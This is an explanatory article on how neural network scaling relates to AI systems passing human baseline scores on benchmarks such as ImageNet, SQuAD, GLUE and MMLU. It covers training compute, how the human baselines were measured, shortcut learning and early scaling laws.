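# Scaling of neural networks and the routine passing of human benchmark scores

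## What a benchmark score and a human baseline are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, which is the score of a specified group of people on the same tasks. Since about 2012, developers have trained neural networks, the kind of software behind nearly all current AI, with more and more computing power. Scores have risen on one test after another, and on many tests the best AI system now matches or exceeds the human baseline. The significance of these results depends on what a benchmark score measures and which people took the test.

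### Networks, loss and training compute

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer multiplies its input by a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. To set the parameters, training software runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes and goes on to the next example.

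The examples a language model learns from, its training data, are text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a collection of web pages with 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. At each point in the text, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69; at one in ten, it is 2.30. A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because a model can do well on its training text by memorising it. They cannot tell from the loss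 whether the model would pass a chemistry exam.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. It is easy to confuse this with a chip's speed, which is operations per second; the two relate as distance does to speed. For language models there is a simple estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all the training tokens.

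GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) starts from an unrounded 174.6 billion parameters and gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations per second for 24 hours. At full speed, one such machine would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3, and a thousand would have needed just under four days.

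Brown and colleagues leave attention, the step in which the network relates each token to others in the text, out of the estimate because it usually takes less than 10% of the total in the models they looked at. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network. For these, N has to be the number of parameters active per token, which is how *Hugging Carbon* (2026) handles them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, needs extra terms because the model also has to produce the attempts. With those adjustments, the formula is still the normal one, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calls it the standard approximation.

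### From tasks to a score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the listed one. The score comes only from the task and the metric, but people use it to make claims about the phenomenon. Software can easily check for exact matches, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review used this metric at least in part.

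*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes the MMLU benchmark. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The researchers set aside five questions per subject as worked examples and 1,540 for adjusting settings, and kept 14,079 for the test. To test GPT-3, they put up to five worked examples before each question and counted the letter from A to D to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The score is the share of correct answers.

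GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Blind guessing among four options gets 25%, so a student who knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would get about the same score as GPT-3. Without the solved examples, the same model scored about 37.7%, a difference of about six points that came only from how the testers presented the questions.

Current systems leave much more room for this kind of thing because they run inside a harness, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory during a test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system, since outsiders often can't separate its parts. They admit that a model then seems more intelligent when someone builds it a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

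### Which people sat the test

MMLU came out with two human baselines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, without giving the test to a group of experts. They used the 95th-percentile score of exam candidates where they could find it (around 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made what they call an educated guess elsewhere. In the year the test appeared, GPT-3 scored above the Mechanical Turk baseline and far below the expert estimate.

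An invented example shows how much the choice can change the human baseline. Three crowd workers and two specialists take a ten-question test, and an AI system gets 7 questions right.

| Who | Questions answered correctly | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd worker A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 6 |
| Crowd worker B | 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Crowd worker C | 1, 4, 7, 9 | 4 |
| Specialist D | 1 to 7, and 10 | 8 |
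| Specialist E | 1 to 9 | 9 |

The AI system scores 7, which is higher than the crowd workers' average of 5 and the average of 6.4 for all five people. It is lower than the specialists' average of 8.5 and the best individual score of 9. If the five people decide each question by majority vote, they score 8, because at least three of them are right on each of questions 1 to 8. If a question counts as solved when anyone solved it, they score 10.

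In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people and more than 40 AI configurations decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. The best AI system scored 94.5%. Crowd workers who described themselves as skilled in English language averaged 68.5%, no better than the 69.0% of those who did not, while local students with good marks in linguistics averaged 80.8%. A majority vote of the students and self-described experts reached 86.2%, and the best person scored 95.7%. The best person's score is only roughly comparable with the best AI system's, because each person answered only 48 items and the AI systems answered all 174. On the best person's 48 items, the top AI score was 89.9%.

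A pooled human score of 100% means that every puzzle was solved by somebody in the group, not that any one person could solve them all. ARC-AGI is a family of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Two people tried the private evaluation tasks of the first version, and according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) they scored 97% and 98% alone and 100% between them, so pooling made little difference. In the second version, every puzzle was solved by at least two of the people who tried it, out of at most ten, so the pooled human score is again 100%. But *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the 407 participants succeeded in only 62% of their attempts. Many of those attempts were at puzzles that did not make the final set, so 62% isn't quite the average person's score on the benchmark either. *H-ARC* (2024) found much the same pattern when ordinary internet users tried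 the first version. About ten people tried each puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them.

In 2025, whether a model beat humans on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, depended on the choice of human baseline. For Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty strong mathematics students and specialists worked in eight teams on 23 problems for four and a half hours. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the eight teams together solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Epoch AI thought the average understated human ability, because no team had a specialist in every field, and the pooled figure overstated it, because the humans got eight tries and the model got one. Reweighting the problems to match the difficulty of the full benchmark raised the human range to 30–52%. The same reweighting would have put the model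 at about 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the correction is unreliable.

A human baseline also depends on how it was measured and how hard the people tried. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019. For six of the tasks, the human score was a majority vote of five crowd workers on 100 random questions, while the AI systems answered the full test. On one task, those 100 questions were only 3% of the test. On another, the workers earned $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low pay explains part of the AI systems' lead.

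Some recent baselines let the humans use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) assigns two people to each task and gives them an AI coding assistant. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests research judgement, takes the best attempt by at least two experienced researchers on each task. They design the experiments themselves, and an AI system writes the code. These baselines are a sensible way to test whether an AI agent adds anything to a person who already has AI tools, and they are harder to beat than an unaided person. Other human scores are assumed without being measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts humans at 100% on household chores and a set of office tasks because people do such things routinely.

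Burnell and colleagues propose replacing the single human baseline with the percentage of adults an AI outperforms. They would test a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI. This would remove much of the ambiguity, but it wouldn't settle how an AI compares with specialists, who are rare in any such sample.

### Records, crossings and saturation

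People often confuse records, crossings and saturation. A record is a new best AI score, regardless of how humans score on the test. A crossing is the first time the best published AI score equals or exceeds the human baseline. Each baseline has its own crossing, so on the invented test the AI system has crossed the crowd workers' baseline but not the specialists'. A benchmark is saturated, regardless of human scores, when the best systems' scores are so close together near the top that it no longer separates them.

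Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a numerical index in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They also state explicitly that systems at human level may still differ measurably from one another, in which case the benchmark is still useful. This was true of MMLU in 2020, when the best system scored 48.9% and crowd workers scored 34.5%. That system still got about half the questions wrong, which left room to measure further improvement.

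A benchmark can also stop distinguishing the leading systems before any of them reaches the human baseline. One SuperGLUE task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In the results that Declerck and colleagues collected, the top five systems scored between 77.1% and 77.7%, too close to rank, and the human baseline was 80.0%. Akhtar and colleagues call this clustering below the ceiling "stagnation", because a better method may separate the scores again. They concede that in practice it is often hard to know where the ceiling is.

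### Two claims

The first claim about this record is that more compute brings gains across many benchmarks. Kaplan and colleagues gave an early version in 2020, finding that a language model's performance depends strongly on scale and only weakly on the network's shape. But they measured performance by loss, and benchmark scores can change quite differently. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used nearly five times the training compute of the 2.7-billion version, yet both scored about 26% on MMLU, close to chance. The full model used roughly fourteen times the compute of the 13-billion version and scored 18 points higher. The 48.9% record belonged to a model with only 11 billion parameters, which its developers had trained further on question-answering data. So the claim needs evidence on how loss relates to scores, and on how much of the gain came from compute rather than better methods.

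The second claim is that crossings have become routine. The subtitle of *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* refers to "rapid crossings" and a "jagged frontier" of tasks on which people keep the lead. For "routine" to mean much, crossings should be frequent, happen soon after a benchmark appears, and be judged against properly measured baselines. The first claim could hold without the second if scores rose everywhere but stayed below those of experts. The way researchers choose tests also affects any count of crossings. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports that its tasks were chosen for the gap between human and machine scores, and machines start out behind on any test chosen that way, so a crossing can only come later. Most benchmarks cannot show a crossing, because only 32.4% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed compare AI scores with a human baseline.

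## The first human scores passed, in games, images and reading, 1997 to 2021

### Chess and Go

Most people first heard of machines surpassing humans through filmed matches against champions. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in New York. Kasparov had won their first match by 4 to 2 the year before. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by 4 to 1 in Seoul.

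In a match like this, the human baseline is a single person. The baseline is about as high as a human one can be, but the sample is tiny. Deep Blue and Kasparov were level after five games, so the sixth decided the match. Chess programs have since become so much stronger than any human player that the narrow margin no longer matters much.

Deep Blue contained no neural network. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002), a paper by the machine's designers, describes 480 purpose-built chess chips that together examined well over 100 million positions a second. The machine judged each position with a formula of about 8,000 features, most of which the team tuned by hand. This approach did not carry over to Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves per turn, against about 35 in chess, and where nobody had written a good formula for judging a position.

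*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned from examples to choose moves and evaluate positions. One network learned to predict the next move from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate which side would win from a given position. During a game, a search program used the first network to pick moves to examine and the second to help evaluate the resulting positions.

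AlphaGo used neural networks, unlike Deep Blue, but each system was built for a single game. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, and AlphaGo's networks could only process a Go board. The ImageNet contest, which started in 2010, was a broader test, with a thousand kinds of object.

### AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories, from "goldfish" to "restaurant", and about 1.2 million training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Each photograph has one official label but may show several things, so a system names five categories per image and is right if the official label is among them. The top-5 error is the share of images it gets wrong. The stricter top-1 error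 allows one guess.

The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In those systems, engineers had designed the measurements of edges, textures and colours, and training fitted only a fairly simple classifier on top. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network that learned directly from the pixels. It is now called AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Its error was 16.4%, which was 9.8 points lower than the runner-up's 26.2% on the same training data. Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, but that entry used extra training images. The runner-up did no better than the 2011 winner, although the organisers had swapped some categories since then.

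*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters in eight layers. The first five layers are convolutional: a small grid of parameters slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The network can therefore detect an edge or a patch of fur anywhere in the picture without separate parameters for each place. In the last three layers, every unit connects to every unit in the layer before, and the final layer outputs a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

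After each weighted sum, the network kept positive values and set negative ones to zero. This rule, called the rectified linear unit, made training several times faster than it was with the smooth curves that were then standard. For each training example, the software also switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers. This method, called dropout, makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images.

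The team trained AlexNet on two graphics chips of a kind sold for video games. The whole network did not fit in one chip's three gigabytes of memory, so they put half of the network on each chip and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. The team expected that faster chips and larger datasets would be enough to improve the results, an early, informal version of the claim that more compute brings better scores.

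Other teams switched quickly, and most entries in 2013 used convolutional networks. The winner's error that year was 11.7%. In 2014 Google's entry, GoogLeNet, lowered the winning error to 6.7%.

### A human baseline from one careful person

Russakovsky and colleagues first measured people on the task for their 2014 paper. Their web page showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example photographs, and the person chose up to five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which categories existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who had practised first.

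The first annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with an error rate of 5.1%. The second practised on 100 images and labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%. The 5.1% figure became known as "human-level performance" on ImageNet. GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.8% on the first annotator's images, so this person still beat the best network in 2014, but GoogLeNet already beat the second annotator by a wide margin. On 204 images that both people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%.

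About six in ten of the first annotator's roughly 76 mistakes came from gaps in knowledge. In 28 of them the annotator could not tell similar species or breeds apart, in a test with more than 120 kinds of dog. In 18 others the annotator had not thought of the right category from a long list. GoogLeNet rarely confused similar species. About a fifth of its errors came from missing small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused none of the annotator's errors. It also did badly on photographs altered with a colour filter.

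Image classifiers passed the human score in February 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94% on the 100,000 test images. The result, from Microsoft, combined the outputs of six networks. Part of the advance was a better way to choose a network's random starting parameters. If each layer halves the size of the signals passing through it, a 22-layer network shrinks them by a factor of about four million, and training stalls. He and colleagues calculated that the starting parameters for rectified units should have a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to a unit, so that the signals stay about the same size from layer to layer.

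Some of the gain came from making the network larger. Widening the layers of the 22-layer network reduced a single network's error on the validation images from 6.27% to 5.71%, but each pass took 2.3 times as many operations. Going from 19 layers to 22 had made almost no difference. Training the widest network took three to four weeks on eight graphics chips.

The margin over the human baseline was 0.16 percentage points, which is too small to mean anything. The human figure is based on 1,500 images, so its 95% margin of error is about 1.1 points either way, and that covers only the choice of images, not the choice of person. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) instead calls ResNet, which won the contest later in 2015, the first network to beat the human figure. That is wrong by publication date, but ResNet's error was 3.57%, and the luck of the sample could hardly explain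 a margin that large. The winning error fell to 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers then ended the classification contest.

Kaiming He and colleagues pointed out that their system still failed on pictures people find easy, especially where context matters. It missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. They did not claim that machines now saw better than people.

### New photographs, more people and corrected labels

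Four years later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether networks would score as well on new images. They assembled 10,000 test images by returning to the photo site Flickr, taking pictures from about the same years as the originals and giving crowd workers nearly the same instructions. The best network's top-1 accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and its top-5 accuracy from 96% to 90%. The drop in top-5 accuracy equalled about five years of progress in the contest.

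An obvious suspicion was that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test images, which they had all been reusing for years. In that case the latest networks should have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The old top-1 accuracy predicted the new one almost perfectly:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A network that scored 70% on the old images would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of about eleven points on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. This is good evidence that progress on ImageNet was real, although tuning could in principle have raised every network's score by about the same amount.

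Recht and colleagues traced the drop to how they had chosen the images. They knew what share of crowd workers had agreed that each image showed its category. On a set of the images with the highest agreement, 93% on average, networks scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. On a set that closely matched the original test's agreement rate, at 73%, they scored about 12 points lower. The researchers had checked the labels in both sets by hand. The choice of images therefore changed top-1 accuracy by 14 points and top-5 accuracy by 10, while the argument about human-level performance had been over a difference of 0.16 points.

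It was still unclear whether the new images were also harder for people. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year testing this for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Trained people first reviewed 40,000 old and new images and recorded every label that fitted, so that nobody would lose points for naming a different object in an image that showed several. Then five trained people took the full test. Their accuracy was the same on the old and new images, but Shankar and colleagues report that every network did worse on the new ones.

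Only the newest networks, from 2020, matched the best of the five people, so by this measure networks reached the human score five years after the headlines. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people were still ahead of the best network by 4 points on the old images and 10 on the new. The networks made up the difference on the remaining categories, mostly animals, which fits the pattern of mistakes from 2014. The study's human sample is also small, but five people and a fairer scoring rule make it a much better guide than one person and a single label.

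Many of ImageNet's official labels turned out to be doubtful. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that, for nearly 40% of images, annotators shown several candidate labels at once picked some other label at least as often as the official one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a relabelling of the 24,889 validation images on which at least one network disagreed with the official label, with five people on each task. It found that the gains of recent networks were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old ones.

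*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent and most thorough correction. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 validation images again with suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, a third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% of the images contained no object from any of the 1,000 categories. Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated in 2014 that only 0.3% of labels were wrong, but they had looked for bad labels among the images that the annotator or GoogLeNet had missed, and a network that has learned the same wrong labels does not miss such images.

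There are signs that this happened. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's score by 5 points and barely changed EVA-02's. EVA-02 scored far higher overall, at 91% against 78%, but on single-label images where the official label was wrong, it was right 36% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4.

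The winner of the last contest, in 2017, missed 2.25% of the test images. If the hidden test images are like the validation images, more than 2.25% of them had no right answer, so no one could reach that score just by recognising what was in the pictures. The last few points of progress must therefore have come partly from better guesses about which labels the labellers had chosen, and a person could not match those guesses without spending years with the training set.

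### Three reading tests

Reading tests went through the same sequence faster. Researchers at Stanford University released SQuAD in June 2016. It has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of words in the passage. GLUE (April 2018) combines nine language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, into one average score. Its successor, SuperGLUE (May 2019), has eight harder tasks.

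| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline | First crossing | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD, exact match | June 2016 | 82.3% | January 2018 | 19 months |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 months |

In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD within days of each other, with 82.65% and 82.44%. Much of the human "error" on this measure came from answers like "in 1998" where the listed answer was "1998". Systems did not pass the human score of 91.2% on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, until that autumn. The paper that introduced SQuAD had reported a lower human exact-match score of 77.0%, which systems passed in 2017.

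BERT, which Google published in October 2018, sped up progress on all of these tests. It first learned to fill in missing words in a large body of books and Wikipedia text, then trained briefly on each task. An ImageNet team in 2012 had started from random parameters, but after BERT, a team could take a network that already handled English well and adapt it to a new test in hours. BERT scored 93.2% F1 on SQuAD and about 80 on GLUE.

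GLUE had no human baseline when it came out. Nangia and Bowman (2019) added one in *Human vs. Muppet*. They briefly trained crowd workers on each task and took the majority answer of five workers on a sample of questions. This gave a score of 87.1, which they called a conservative estimate of human performance. Within months, in June 2019, XLNet, a successor to BERT, passed this baseline with a score of 88.4.

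On SuperGLUE, BERT started almost 20 points behind people. By October 2019 Google's T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, had reached 88.9, less than a point below the human score of 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score in January 2021 with 90.3.

DeBERTa's half-point lead is no more reliable than the ImageNet margin of 2015. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* showed that the human scores on six of the tasks came from only 100 questions each. A true score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 points. Averaging over eight tasks reduces this to about one point, which is still more than DeBERTa's lead. The paper also found low pay on one task, which biases the human score downward. These results suggest that by early 2021 the best systems matched groups of crowd workers on these questions, which is a real achievement but a much smaller one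 than reading as well as people do.

### Right answers by shortcut

Even when the baseline is measured perfectly, a system can answer correctly using a method that fails outside the test. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The system learns a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, and the cue also works on the test because the test questions come from the same source.

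In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) looked for shortcuts on SQuAD by ending each passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. Their software replaced names and numbers in the question with similar ones, and adjectives with their opposites. It then combined the altered question with a fake answer of the right type to form a statement, and crowd workers corrected the grammar. For a question about which quarterback was 38 years old at one Super Bowl, the added sentence might give another quarterback's shirt number at a differently named event.

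The correct answer was still in the passage and nothing contradicted it, but the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. Many systems had evidently learned to look for the sentence that shared the most words with the question and take a name or number from it. People's F1 also fell, from about 93% to about 80%, when the test tried several added sentences and counted the worst result. With a single added sentence chosen at random, people scored about 89%, so most of their drop came from having several chances to make a mistake.

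The experiment shows that SQuAD scores could not have revealed this fault. It doesn't show that the systems that passed the human score in January 2018 had the fault, because it tested earlier systems. In 2018, Stanford researchers including Jia and Liang responded with a second version of SQuAD, which added more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer. Systems passed the human baseline on that version in March 2019, less than a year after its release.

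In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that BERT used a shortcut in natural language inference. In this GLUE task, the system reads two sentences and judges whether the second must be true if the first is. In the usual training data, a second sentence that only reuses words from the first nearly always follows from it, so a system can do well by checking for shared words and ignoring their order.

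HANS is a test on which the overlap rule, that a sentence follows from another if the other contains all its words, fails half the time. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", although the second contains every word of the first. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates, and the second sentence follows from the first in half of them. Random guessing would score 50% on either half. BERT scored about 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, it was right almost every time when the second sentence followed. When it didn't follow, BERT and the three other systems in the study were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, which is what a system would score if it nearly always answered yes.

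When McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the systems did much better on HANS. The networks could learn the distinction, but the standard training data did little to teach it, so a shortcut is partly a fault of the data. This doesn't make the above-human scores on GLUE more reliable, because those systems were trained on the standard data and tested on more of the same.

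Systems gained points from the ImageNet labels and the reading shortcuts for the same reason. The test questions came from the same process as the training examples, so learning the patterns of that process raised a system's score. Most people taking the test had not seen thousands of examples of how the labellers worked.

### An early chart of crossings

By 2021, models had passed the human scores on enough benchmarks for researchers to put them on one chart. *Dynabench* (Kiela and colleagues, 2021) opens with this chart, which plots scores over time with a line for each benchmark, including handwritten digits (the MNIST test), telephone speech, ImageNet, both versions of SQuAD, and GLUE. To make the tests comparable, the researchers set the first score on each benchmark at −1 and the human baseline at 0, so a line rises above 0 when models pass the human baseline.

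For ImageNet, the scale sets the first year's winning error of 28.2% at −1 and the human error of 5.1% at 0, a gap of 23.1 points. AlexNet's error of 16.4% was 11.3 points above the human error, so it scores −0.49. GoogLeNet scores −0.07. The result of He and colleagues scores +0.007, so close to 0 that it appears on the human line in a printed chart.

Models took many years to reach the human score on the older tests but far less time on the newer language tests. ImageNet took nearly five years and GLUE took 14 months. Kiela and colleagues therefore gave up fixed tests. They built a website where people write questions over several rounds, each meant to fool the best current model, so that the test gets harder as models improve.

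The chart suggests that crossings were speeding up, but the evidence is thin. It covers only a handful of popular tests and uses every human baseline as reported, including the one that rests on a single annotator. Shankar and colleagues' results would move ImageNet's crossing to 2020, doubling the time it took. The three reading tests show no trend, taking 19, 14 and 20 months. The one big change came between the image tests and the language tests, and much of it probably came from using networks that had already learned from large amounts of text before being trained or tested on the benchmark. Finding out whether the times kept shrinking requires looking at the much larger set of benchmarks that followed.

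## How loss falls as networks grow, 2017 to 2022

In 2012, the AlexNet team expected that faster chips and larger datasets would be enough to improve their results, but they could not say by how much. From 2017, researchers measured the improvement by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. They found that loss fell along a curve smooth enough to predict the loss of networks nobody had built yet. Researchers call a formula fitted to such results a scaling law. By 2022, developers were using scaling laws to choose the size of their most expensive models, and had already chosen the wrong size once.

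### Power laws in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). In each field they took subsets of a large training set, each about twice the size of the one before. For each subset they searched for the network size with the lowest error on a fixed held-out set, and recorded that error. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-chip time.

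In all four fields, the error followed a power law:

error ≈ k × m^(−β)

Here m is the number of training examples, and k and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Under a power law, ten times as much data multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−β), whatever the starting point. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the results fall on a straight line, and a larger β makes the line steeper.

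| Task | Measure | Exponent β | Error left after ten times more data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | top-5 error | 0.488 | 33% |
| Image classification | top-1 error | 0.309 | 49% |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% |
| Translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | 74% |
| Language modelling, by character | loss | 0.094 | 81% |
| Language modelling, by word | loss | 0.066 | 86% |

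Language modelling had the worst returns on data of the four fields, but its curves were also the most regular.

Better network designs lowered the line without making it steeper. Two quite different designs for predicting words had exponents within about 1% of each other. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, so in their experiments a better design reduced loss by a fixed proportion.

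The power law held only over a middle range of training set sizes. With fewer than about 25 training images per category, image classifiers did little better than chance. The researchers expected errors to level off once training sets were large enough, because some examples are mislabelled or ambiguous, but none of their real tasks had reached that point.

### What ten times more compute buys

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for the Transformer, the attention-based design behind GPT-3. Their networks ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. Their datasets ranged from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. A network's shape mattered so little that one with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network of about the same size.

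They fitted three laws, each for the case where the other two quantities are not holding the network back:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for parameters

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for training tokens

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for compute, in petaflop/s-days

Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by 16%, ten times as much data by 20%, and ten times as much compute, split optimally between the two, by 11%. The compute law gives a loss of 2.66 at one petaflop/s-day, 2.37 at ten, 2.11 at a hundred and 1.88 at a thousand. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Across those four compute levels, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 7% to 9%, 12% and 15%.

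These are steeply diminishing returns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that each doubling lowers the loss by only a few percent. But whether an 11% lower loss is worth ten times the compute depends on the price of compute and on what the model can do at the lower loss, and the law covers neither. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending at the top of their range, but they accepted that it must bend somewhere, because nobody can predict text perfectly and the loss cannot reach zero.

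The team also worked out how to spend a larger compute budget. Training compute C is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a larger network has to train on fewer tokens. Larger networks learned more from each token, and the best plan seemed to be training a very large network and stopping long before it finished improving. In their fit, the best network size N grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens D as C^0.27. With a hundred times more compute, a developer would make the network 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as many tokens.

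### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

The computer scientist Rich Sutton had already made the general case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods using computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods can use it. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system.

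Sutton drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. AlexNet fits his argument well, but Deep Blue fits it only partly, because its fast search depended on features that people had mostly tuned by hand.

The argument generalises from past cases and gives neither a rate of improvement nor a limit on the problems it covers. The economist Brad DeLong republished the essay as *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (DeLong, 2025). He accepts that scaling has kept outperforming other approaches, but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for this to continue, and what researchers should do about the others once returns diminish.

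Kaplan's laws described how fast models improve at one task, predicting text. GPT-3, which came out four months later, showed that a good text predictor could also do other tasks. It was ten times larger than any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes giving the model each new task purely as text, with an instruction and usually some solved examples, and never adjusting its parameters. The paper calls this few-shot learning when the text includes several examples. BERT and its successors had needed extra training for every benchmark.

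GPT-3 correctly answered 14.6% of the factual questions in Natural Questions with no examples and 29.9% with 64. Its score on the quiz questions in TriviaQA rose from 64.3% to 71.2%. It still usually scored below specialised systems. The best system with access to reference documents scored 54.4% on Natural Questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, GPT-3 scored 60.5% without examples, against 91.4% for the best system trained for the task. People changed their minds because a network trained only to predict text could attempt all these tasks, and larger versions were much better at them.

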